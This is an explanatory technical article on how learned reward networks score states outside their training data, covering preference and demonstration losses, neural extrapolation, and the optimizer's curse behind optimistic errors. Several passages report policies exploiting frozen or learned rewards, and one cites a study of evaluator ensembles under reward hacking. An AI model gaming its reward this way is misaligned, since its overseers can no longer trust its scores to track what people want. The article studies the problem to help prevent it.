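# How learned reward networks behave on states outside their training data

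## What does the training data tell a reward network, and what does it leave open?

A reward network is a neural network that scores situations according to what people want. Its training data come from people, who either demonstrate a task or judge which of two attempts at it is better. Engineers need such networks because reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, requires a numerical score, and for many tasks nobody can write a formula for that score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. Having a person score every attempt would be impractical, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead had contractors compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of short video clips, which took between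 30 minutes and five hours per task. They fitted a network to the answers and trained the program on the network's scores. Developers of language models adopted the method and usually call the network a reward model.

The human judgments in that work covered less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. Many of the others will resemble something that people judged, but some will not. The reward network's scores for those are extrapolations, which may be right, wrong but harmless, or wrong in a way that ruins the program's behavior.

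### States, policies and return

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature (e.g. 65°F), and the actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is +1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, often with later rewards discounted, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The thermostat's designer wrote the reward formula by hand. In reward learning, a network replaces that formula, and the true reward is the score that the people who supplied the data would want the network to give.

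A simpler version of the same scheme applies to language models. Lambert describes a setup in which the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and the episode ends there, so no action leads to a new state. The reward model gives a single score to the prompt and response together, and that pair serves as the state. Off-data states are states that are neither in the training data nor close to any state in it. Examples might be a robot posture that no demonstrator ever took up, or a prompt and response unlike any that people compared.

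### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Write R(1) and R(2) for the network's scores summed over each clip. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of comparisons, then gives

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp R(1) / (exp R(1) + exp R(2)).

This is the logistic function of the difference R(1) − R(2). A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance that the person picks clip 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. The training loss is

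loss = − sum, over all compared pairs, of log P(the clip that the person preferred).

Each comparison raises the score of the preferred clip and lowers that of the other by the same amount, in proportion to 1 − P, so a comparison whose outcome the network already predicts with 99% confidence changes the scores very little. For language models, two responses to the same prompt replace the clips. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accurately describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It also calls the inference "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

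### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration comes without a worse attempt to set beside it, so the training procedure has to supply one. Inverse reinforcement learning is the name for recovering a reward from expert behavior, and its most common form rests on a maximum-entropy model of the expert. Under that model the probability that the expert follows a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is proportional to the exponential of its total score. The expert mostly does well and makes costly mistakes rarely. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, state the model in terms of costs, and with the signs turned round for rewards the loss is

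loss = − (average of R over the demonstrated trajectories) + log Z,

where Z is the sum of exp R over every possible trajectory. The minus sign on the average makes training raise the scores of demonstrations. The log Z term pushes back, since without it the network could reduce the loss by raising all its scores together.

In this exact form, the loss depends on the reward of every possible trajectory. But computing Z is feasible only in problems with few states, so practical methods estimate it from a set of background samples. Each gradient step then raises R on the demonstrations and lowers R on the background samples, most strongly on those that already score high. Earlier methods drew these samples uniformly or from the neighborhood of the demonstrations, while Finn and colleagues took them from a policy that they trained alongside the reward. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When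 Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, run the policy inside a learned model of the environment.

Finn and colleagues found that with small batches, the loss often fell without limit unless they also added the demonstrations to the background set. If a demonstrated trajectory is missing from that set, its score appears only in the term that favors raising it, so nothing in the loss limits how high the score goes. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) treats the same remedy as a way to improve coverage.

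In practice, both losses are sums over sampled states. The comparison loss sums over the clips that people compared, and the demonstration loss sums over the demonstrations and the background samples. A state that appears in none of these contributes no term to either loss.

### Four states, two of them visited

Suppose a robot is putting away a plate and only four outcomes are possible: the plate is in the rack (A), on the counter (B), in pieces on the floor (C), or back in the cupboard (D). People compare A with B ten times and prefer A eight times. No one compares C or D with any other outcome.

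Suppose first that the "network" is a lookup table with one adjustable number per state. A and B start at 0, and random initialization sets C to 0.9 and D to −0.4. The loss is lowest when the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A to B equals 0.8, which requires a gap of log 4, about 1.39, between their scores. Each step moves A and B by equal and opposite amounts, so they finish at 0.69 and −0.69. The loss doesn't depend on C or D, so their gradients are zero and their scores don't change. This leaves C, the broken plate, with the highest score in the table.

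In the smallest example where states share weights, there are two weights, both starting at 0, and each state has two features. A state's score is the first weight times its first feature plus the second weight times its second feature. Suppose A has features (1, 0) and B has (0, 1). Training on the same ten comparisons changes the weights to 0.69 and −0.69, which gives A and B the same scores as before. The scores of C and D depend on their features, and the last two columns below show two possibilities. In version I, C has features (3, 1) and D has (1, 2). In version II, C has (1, 3) and D has (2, 1).

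| State | Compared? | Lookup table, start | Lookup table, end | Shared weights I, end | Shared weights II, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the rack | yes | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B, on the counter | yes | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| C, in pieces | no | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| D, in the cupboard | no | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

Both shared-weight versions fit the human answers equally well, but one scores the broken plate twice as high as the plate in the rack, while the other correctly scores it lowest. The difference comes entirely from the features, which in a deep network result from random initial weights and training on other states.

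Training a reward network of any size on one comparison almost always changes its scores for other states. If g(s) is the gradient of the network's score for state s with respect to its weights, then one small training step on "A preferred to B" changes the score of another state C in proportion to the inner product of g(C) with g(A) − g(B). This product is zero in a lookup table, where each state has its own weight, but almost never in a network. Its sign determines whether C's score rises or falls, and nobody chose that sign.

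Learning from demonstrations can also leave the rewards of C and D undetermined. Suppose the expert leaves the plate in the rack (A) eight times out of ten and on the counter (B) twice. The exact maximum-entropy loss keeps pushing the rewards of C and D down without limit, because the normalizer Z includes them and the expert never produces them. If Z is instead estimated from samples of A and B alone, the reward gap between A and B is again 1.39, but the loss no longer depends on C or D. Adding a broken plate (C) to the background samples would make the loss depend on C again.

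Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) remark in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that even a lookup table would learn the correct reward from infinite data if the data came from the right distribution. But a million more comparisons of rack and counter would leave C at 0.9.

### Ambiguity, error and freedom

People who say that a learned reward is "underdetermined" or "wrong" may have any of three conditions in mind, and the remedies differ.

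The reward is ambiguous even on the training data, because many rewards explain the same human behavior equally well. Adding 5 to the rewards of both A and B, for example, changes no predicted preference. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that a uniform shift of all returns cannot be detected from preferences and does not affect which policy is best. Christiano and colleagues handled this by normalizing their scores. Demonstrations leave the reward more ambiguous. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) restates a theorem, proved by economists in 2002, that two rewards produce the same expert policy exactly when they differ by a certain state-dependent term, known as potential shaping. This ambiguity would remain even if the data recorded the expert in every state.

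A reward network can also misjudge states that people did compare or demonstrate. One cause is sampling error, since ten comparisons may split eight to two when a thousand would have split nine to one. Contractors also make mistakes, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that 10% of answers are random. More labels on the same states reduce sampling error but do not fix a poor statistical model. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends the Bradley–Terry model for its simple loss, without claiming that it captures every source of variation in people's preferences.

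Training data can leave a learned reward largely undetermined in states they rarely or never cover. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, describe this in small grid environments where the policy that gathered the data mostly stayed in one room. The reward in the other room was "largely unconstrained by the data". Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove a related limit for learning from demonstrations. Their learner has recordings of an expert and of a second policy that may explore more widely. Even infinitely many recordings would not show what follows a state and action that the second policy never reaches, so the data do not determine the full set of rewards compatible with the expert.

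The training data determine an inner and an outer bound on the set of rewards compatible with the expert's behavior. The inner set contains only rewards that are certainly compatible, and the outer set is certain to include every compatible reward. If the data contain only recordings of a deterministic expert, every reward in the inner set scores the expert's action at least as high as any other action in the same state. This excludes the common case of an expert who gives up something now for a larger gain later. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is then close to copying the expert's actions.

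### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

A common way to check a reward network is to train it on some of the human comparisons and count how often it correctly predicts the rest. Christiano and colleagues held out 1/e of the data, about 37%, for each network they trained, and tuned a penalty on large weights until the loss on the held-out data was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. This guards well against overfitting, but the held-out comparisons come from the same pool as the training comparisons, so they don't test the network on states unlike those in the pool.

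In the plate example, every held-out comparison is between A and B. The network that scores the broken plate at 1.39 therefore has the same held-out accuracy as the one that scores it at −1.39, and adding 5 to every score doesn't change the accuracy either. Held-out accuracy measures error on the data. It can't detect ambiguity, which changes no predictions, or freedom, which changes predictions only for pairs outside the test set. A test set that included broken plates would distinguish the two networks, but its designers would have to think of including them.

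Leike and colleagues want a reward network to be accurate on states the policy has never visited, so that it steers the policy toward good states and away from bad ones before the policy reaches them. This kind of test cannot verify that accuracy. They also note that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on.

### The offline case

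The training data leaves a reward network's scores on unfamiliar states unconstrained, but this does less damage while people keep labeling. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the policy produces behavior, people compare clips of it, and the network is refit to all comparisons so far, with all three processes running at the same time. Because the clips show the policy's own behavior, its mistakes affect which labels people supply next. If the robot starts breaking plates because C scores 0.9, the contractors will see clips of broken plates. If they prefer the rack nine times out of ten, refitting puts C about 2.2 below A, and the reward no longer favors breaking plates.

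Offline, the data are a fixed log, so this repair is unavailable. It is also unavailable for a frozen reward, meaning a reward network that gets no further training while a policy is optimized against it. Leike and colleagues report that policies learned to exploit frozen rewards in early experiments, and they explain that without new feedback, the loopholes a policy discovers "cannot be corrected". Zeng and colleagues point out that a learner working from demonstrations without access to the environment must also estimate how the environment responds to actions, and errors in that estimate carry over into the reward.

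One method subtracts a penalty wherever its learned model of the environment is uncertain, which keeps the policy near familiar states while the reward is being fitted. A theorem shows that good coverage of the states and actions the expert visits is enough for the fitted reward to explain the expert's choices almost as well as the best reward available. The theorem does not bound the score of states the expert avoided.

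In simulations with 5,000 expert demonstrations, data coverage mattered a lot for some robots and little for others. On the running robot HalfCheetah, the learned policy earned a true return of about 7,600 when the environment model was trained on recordings of mediocre running and about 11,200 when expert data were mixed in, compared with 12,200 for the expert. On Walker2d, the same change raised the return only from about 4,000 to 4,200, while the expert earned 5,400. Zeng and colleagues also took a reward fitted with the mixed dataset, used it to score the transitions in a different dataset, and trained a policy on the result. That policy did about as well as one trained with a reward fitted directly to the second dataset, so a reward learned offline can carry over to data it was not fitted on.

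## What do neural networks output far from their training data?

Many neural networks consist of units that apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The table shows three small networks of this kind, each with a single input x. They give the same output for any x between 0 and 1, because ReLU(x − 1) is 0 until x passes 1.

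| Function | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −8 |

These functions fit training data between 0 and 1 equally well, and which one is best outside that range depends on the task. Suppose x is the force with which a robot scrubs a plate, and people compared only gentle scrubbing, where more force got the plate cleaner. A force of 10 breaks the plate, so the function that gives −8 is closest to the true reward. If x is instead the distance a robot has run, the function that gives 10 is correct. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ReLU(x) implies a 99.99% chance that people prefer x = 10 to x = 1, while the function that gives −8 implies a 0.01% chance.

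All three have the form ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(x − 1), which equals 10 − 9c at x = 10. The unit ReLU(x − 1) outputs 0 on every training input, so c keeps its random starting value, like the broken plate's score in the lookup table.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls c toward 0 and so favors ReLU(x). Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, proves a general version of this result for networks with one input, one hidden layer and an unpenalized linear term. Among such networks that fit the data exactly, those with the smallest weights continue the straight line through the last two data points forever. Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent finds these networks.

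### Straight lines away from the data

Networks with many inputs behave in a similar way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that the output of a ReLU network becomes a linear function of distance along any ray from the origin. If v is the ray's direction and t the distance traveled along it, then as t grows,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β·h,

where h is a further step along the ray and β is a slope that depends on the direction and on the training data. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on squared error, in an idealized limit where the layer is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitely small.

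Along the ray, each hidden unit's input changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once and the unit switches on or off at most once. Beyond the last switch, the network's output is a sum of linear functions and is therefore linear. This argument shows that every finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along every ray, but it doesn't show how far out this happens. The theorem adds that t has to be of order 1/ε to bring the slope within ε of its final value. Units that switch late have weights almost perpendicular to the ray, so there are few of them and each adds little to the slope.

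In experiments, the networks' outputs began to follow straight lines almost at the edge of the training data. Xu and colleagues fitted linear regressions to the outputs of networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, and the fits always explained more than 99% of the variation. Networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions therefore failed to follow those functions beyond the training data.

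The networks did continue linear functions correctly, provided that the training data covered every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training or some inputs were always positive. A reward network's data can easily have such gaps. If a demonstrator always holds the gripper level, the gripper's tilt is constant in the data, and no example constrains the network's slope in that direction.

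Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU classifier by a large enough number brings the probability of some class as close to 1 as one likes. The classifier computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. As the input is scaled up, each score eventually changes linearly, so the differences between scores with different slopes grow without limit. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes within a linear region, which Hein and colleagues consider hard to violate in a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not prevent the effect.

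The Bradley–Terry model is the softmax function with two options. A reward network that extrapolates in straight lines will therefore predict near-certain human preferences between many pairs of states far from its training data, even though no one has compared states like these.

### Drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite, that the outputs of image and text networks came closer to a single constant as the test data shifted further from the training data. They trained the networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions, such as blurred or noisy photographs, sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs, and product reviews by new customers. They measured the shift by how easily a separately trained small classifier could tell the test data from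 the training data.

That constant was close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. With squared error, it is the average training label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. With the third loss, the network predicts a mean and a spread, and the optimal constant solution has a large spread. Predicted spreads rose as the inputs became less familiar, so not all outputs simply shrink toward zero.

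Each layer of a neural network multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias, a learned number that does not depend on the input. In trained networks, the weight matrices mostly amplify the few directions along which familiar inputs vary. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of them. If each of five layers halved the signal from an unfamiliar input relative to a familiar one, 1/32 of the relative signal would remain at the end, and the biases would determine most of the output.

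Kang and colleagues also tested what the biases produce by themselves. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, the remaining layers output nearly the optimal constant solution. They proved a version of the shrinking for deep ReLU networks without biases, where training favors weight matrices that are close to rank one, which pass on mostly a single direction. Networks with batch or layer normalization, which rescales features, showed similar trends.

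Adversarial images of handwritten digits were an exception. An adversarial image is made by searching for a small change that makes a network give a badly wrong output. These images were easy to tell from the training images, yet the network's outputs on them were farther from the constant than its outputs on ordinary digits. Their features were larger at every layer, possibly because the search had aligned them with the weights. The outputs of a network that estimated people's ages also moved away from the constant when the photographs contained speckled noise. It predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

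The exception for adversarial inputs matters a great deal for reward networks, because a policy trained for high scores favors the unfamiliar states whose reward the network most overestimates, rather than sampling them at random. The drift is typical behavior on unfamiliar inputs and does not limit the error on the worst ones.

### Large inputs and unfamiliar inputs

The linear result and the constant result are compatible because they concern different kinds of distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues let the input grow without limit in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues test inputs that differ in kind from the training data but aren't much larger. A blurred photograph, for example, still has pixel values in the usual range. Hein and colleagues caution that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images for the same reason.

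A single network can show both behaviors. In a ReLU network without biases, the kind in the proof by Kang and colleagues, doubling the input doubles the output. Suppose the network outputs 5 on a familiar input and 0.01 on an unfamiliar input of the same size. The unfamiliar input has almost no effect, as the constant result predicts. But if the unfamiliar input is multiplied by 1,000, the output becomes 10, twice the output on the familiar input.

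The theory of very wide networks gives a more general account. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, start from a known formula for the output of such a network after training. In words,

trained output at x = starting output at x + weighted sum of the corrections made at the training points.

The weights in this sum depend on the inner products between the gradient at x and the gradient at each training point. The same kind of inner product determined how a comparison of A and B changed the score of C. For standard ReLU networks, these inner products grow with the size of x, so the corrections also grow, and for some datasets the average output over random initializations has no upper limit. When inputs have very many dimensions and moderate size, the inner products are nearly the same for all inputs, so the corrections are too, and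 the outputs settle near one value. Ziomek and colleagues offer this as the link to the constant result.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, draw a similar distinction based on architecture. They expect outputs to grow without bound in networks that predict an unrestricted number from a few inputs without normalization, but to drift toward a constant when the input has many dimensions and normalization or a softmax bounds the values. They add that the constant can be more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a huge one.

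Some reward networks fall on each side of this division. A robot's reward network may take a short list of joint angles and speeds as input. In a fall, the speeds can be many times larger than in any demonstration, so straight-line growth is a real possibility. A network that scores camera images gets pixel values within a fixed range, so the constant result better predicts its typical output.

### Units that saturate

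The output of a tanh unit levels off, approaching 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that a tanh network approaches a constant along every ray, so its scores do not grow without limit. The constant depends on the direction, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is close to the values seen in training.

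Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on the function x² for x between −3 and 3, where it never exceeds 9. Outside that range, a network of sigmoid units, which level off at 0 and 1, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network flattens out because its units saturate one after another, and each keeps adding its final value to the sum. A reward network with such plateaus would give off-data states more than twice the best score in its training data.

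GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but a network fitting x² needs some units that grow to the left and some that grow to the right. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks on x², and 14 of them grew without limit on both sides. One of them output about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

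Layer normalization limits the output more reliably. It rescales a layer's features to a standard size, so a very large input can't produce very large features there. Ziomek and colleagues prove that in an infinitely wide network, one such layer at any depth keeps the average output over random initializations within finite bounds, whatever the data, though the upper bound can be far above the training labels.

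Ziomek and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on a real task, predicting a structural property of proteins larger than any in training. Networks with layer normalization explained 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for networks without it, although the two were nearly equal on proteins of familiar size. They warn that bounded extrapolation is not always correct, since some trends continue beyond the training data.

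### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, usually apply a normalization just before the final output. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, prove that this normalization alone bounds the output for all inputs. They tested the effect on transformers trained to predict an unknown polynomial's value at one point, given several other points on it. The training polynomials had coefficients between −1 and 1.

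For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 on coefficients in the training range, 0.04 when the range was twice as wide, and 27 when it was ten times as wide. At ten times the width, always predicting 0 would give an error of about 44, while ordinary least squares solves the problem exactly. When the targets became too large, the predictions flattened at fixed values.

The ceiling was only part of the cause. Naim and colleagues trained another transformer without the final normalization, and its error at ten times the range was even larger, about 36. They also traced part of the error to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. As the point to be predicted moved outside the training range, attention in the first layer concentrated on fewer and fewer of the examples, until the model was effectively using about two.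 Forcing attention to spread more evenly did not restore correct predictions. These were small transformers trained on synthetic problems, so the numbers may not carry over to large language models.

The bound also applies to any reward model that computes its score from a final normalized layer, but it may be too loose to be useful. Suppose the layer has 4,096 features, the normalization has its standard settings, and the weights that produce the score form a vector of length 1. The score can then lie anywhere between about −64 and 64. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of only 4.6 means a 99% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so a reward model can stay well within the bound and still rank a terrible response far above every good one.

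### Where a reward network's fallback lies

If a reward network's outputs drift toward a constant on unfamiliar states, the effect on a policy depends on how that constant compares with the scores of familiar states. The drift does no harm if the constant is lower than those scores, because the policy loses reward by leaving familiar states, but a higher constant makes almost any unfamiliar state attractive to the policy.

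Kang and colleagues give an example in which predictions that approached a constant made a system more cautious. They trained a network to predict the reward for each action in an image-labeling task, where a correct label earned 1, a wrong label −4 and declining to answer 0. With ten classes, the average reward for choosing any one label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, while the average for declining is 0. As the images became noisier, the predictions approached these averages, and the system declined to answer more often. It became more cautious because the training data included numerical rewards for bad choices as well as good ones.

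Human comparisons contain no such numbers. The implications for the constant are inferred from the form of the loss, and none of the experiments above tested them on a network trained from comparisons. If the network gives every state the same score k, two clips of n steps each both sum to nk, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, whatever k is. Every constant is therefore an optimal constant solution as long as the two options win equally often on average, and the clips' order on the screen carries no information. The bias of the network's last layer adds the same amount to both sums and cancels, so it gets no gradient from the comparisons. Biases in earlier layers do change during training, but the loss doesn't push them toward any particular level.

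The plate example shows that the fallback score can be higher or lower than the scores of familiar states. Suppose a network has one non-negative feature and computes its score as a weight times that feature, plus a final bias of 0. An unfamiliar state whose feature shrinks to zero then scores 0. As before, training has to make the network score the rack (A) 1.39 higher than the counter (B).

| Feature of A | Feature of B | Learned weight | Score of A | Score of B | Fallback score |
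|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −2.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 0 |

Both networks fit the comparisons equally well. In the top row, a state that produces no signal outscores the plate in the rack, and in the bottom row it ranks below even the plate on the counter. When a network has many features, some raising scores and others lowering them, the fallback score may well lie among the scores of familiar states, so unfamiliar states would outrank the worse states that people compared.

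Normalizing the scores afterward, as Christiano and colleagues did, shifts the network's fallback output far from its training data along with every other score, so the ranking stays the same. Comparisons between clips of different lengths partly constrain the absolute level of reward, because adding a constant k to the reward at every step favors the longer clip if k is positive and the shorter one if k is negative. This doesn't help language reward models, which score each response only once.

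Learning from demonstrations has the same gap. When all trajectories are equally long, adding a constant to every state's reward raises the demonstrations' average score and the log Z term by the same amount, so the loss does not change. Training may leave the network's fallback reward on unfamiliar states safably below the reward on demonstrations, but the loss does not require this unless the background samples include unfamiliar states. A designer can avoid relying on training for this by choosing a reward function that is built to give lower scores farther from the data.

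Direct evidence from language models shows that the fallback output can be high or low. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, starting from the pretrained language model Llama 2 7B, to output 1 for a factually correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it. Half of the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version of the data and all incorrect in another. When the reward models were tested on new questions, their predictions for less familiar questions were closer to 1 in the first version and closer to 0 in the second, whether the answer was right or wrong.

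The fallback output here came from the labels on the unfamiliar training examples, not from the average over all the data. Unlike comparisons, these labels were absolute, so they could set the level of that output. An ordinary dataset can set it too high. In the same study, a reward model trained on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, a more capable model, greatly overestimated the accuracy of text on unfamiliar subjects. The training data probably taught it to score unfamiliar claims highly by including correct facts that it could not check.

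## Why do the errors turn out to be optimistic?

Neither straight-line extrapolation nor drift toward a constant favors high scores over low ones. Yet researchers often write that neural networks overestimate unfamiliar inputs, as *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) does when it introduces a reward learned from demonstrations.

A policy that chooses states by their predicted reward tends to choose ones whose reward the network overestimates, even if the network's average error over all states is zero. The average error over unfamiliar states can be positive or negative, depending on the training data.

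### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and the client takes the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options each have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the client should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. With ten options, the expected shortfall is 1.54.

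If the errors are symmetric around zero, the highest estimate is too low only when all the estimates are too low. The probability of this is 1/8 for three options and 1/1,024 for ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers options of different true value. Let "pick" be the option with the highest estimate and "best" the option with the highest true value. Then

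estimate(pick) − true(pick) ≥ estimate(pick) − true(best) ≥ estimate(best) − true(best).

The first inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than the best one, and the second because no estimate is higher than the pick's. The errors don't affect which option is truly best, so the right-hand side averages zero if every estimate is unbiased. The pick's error therefore averages at least zero. The proof does not require the errors to be symmetric, normal or independent.

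Selection can create a bias even with a single candidate, if the candidate has to pass a threshold. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a harmful change with a true effect of −e, which a system accepts only if a noisy measurement shows an improvement. The measurement error has mean 0 and standard deviation e, but it averages about 1.53e among accepted changes. A similar threshold applies to unfamiliar states when a policy leaves the demonstrated states only for states that score higher.

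### One hundred unvisited states

Suppose a reward network correctly gives every demonstrated state a score of 1, and every unvisited state is truly worth 0. The network's scores for unvisited states are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An unvisited state outscores the demonstrated ones if its error is more than two standard deviations above zero, which has probability 0.023. With 100 unvisited states, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.90.

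| Unvisited states | Chance that at least one scores above 1 | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | over 0.999 | 2.43 |

The average error over all unvisited states is zero in every row. An engineer who tested unvisited states at random would find no bias and would have to test about 44, on average, to find one that scored above 1.

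The highest score grows slowly with the number of states. The largest of N normally distributed errors averages at most √(2 log N) standard deviations, and this average approaches that limit as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this classical result to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Real networks give similar outputs for similar inputs, so 100 neighboring states offer fewer than 100 independent chances of a large error. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of correlation with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one estimate is too high is 75%. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears.

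### When optimism leads to a bad choice

A choice can still be good when the error at the chosen state is positive. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting figures in their original paper, report results for three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ and an error standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment falls from 0.85 at Δ = 0 to 0.54 at Δ = 1 and 0.21 at Δ = 2. At Δ = 2, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

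In the example with 100 unvisited states, the choice goes wrong because the network's scores are noisier for unvisited states than for demonstrated ones, and noisier scores are more likely to be the highest. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only when the other nine all underestimate its value, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

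Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze the same kind of contest between correct and incorrect answers. If correct answers have the higher average score but the scores of incorrect answers vary more, accuracy first improves with the number of samples and then falls toward zero. For normally distributed scores, they estimate that the incorrect answers catch up at

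n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Putting the demonstrated and unvisited states into this formula gives means of 1 and 0, standard deviations of 0 and 0.5, and a crossover at about 7 states. By direct calculation, the chance that an unvisited state has the highest score reaches 50% at about 30. The formula gives a lower number because it uses √(2 log N), which is too large when N is small.

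Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value, and shrinking noisier estimates more. Suppose a designer believed that unvisited states have true values averaging 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A score of 1.25 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 would then shrink to 0.25, well below the demonstrated states. This method is difficult to apply to a reward network, which outputs a score but no estimate of how large its error is likely to be. Ben-Haim raises the same objection to the method in general, asking where the probability distributions would come from.

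### Averaging several networks

Engineers can reduce the noise by training several networks and averaging their scores. For five networks with independent errors, the standard deviation of the error falls from 0.5 to 0.22. An unvisited state then outscores the demonstrated ones only if its score is about 4.5 standard deviations too high, and the chance that this happens for at least one of 100 unvisited states falls from 0.90 to about 0.0004.

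Networks trained on the same task will share some of their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of J equally noisy networks:

variance = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

where σ² is the error variance of one network and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two networks. As J grows, the variance approaches ρσ² instead of zero. For five networks and 100 unvisited states, the formula gives the following results.

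| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that at least one of 100 scores above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.0004 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Afrin and Shihab found that four learned judges of language-model responses were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. At that rate, four networks would leave a 51% chance that an unvisited state wins, compared with 0.3% for four independent networks. The judges may be worth more than 1.5 independent ones, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge. They prove that noise in that judge is indistinguishable from an error that all the others share.

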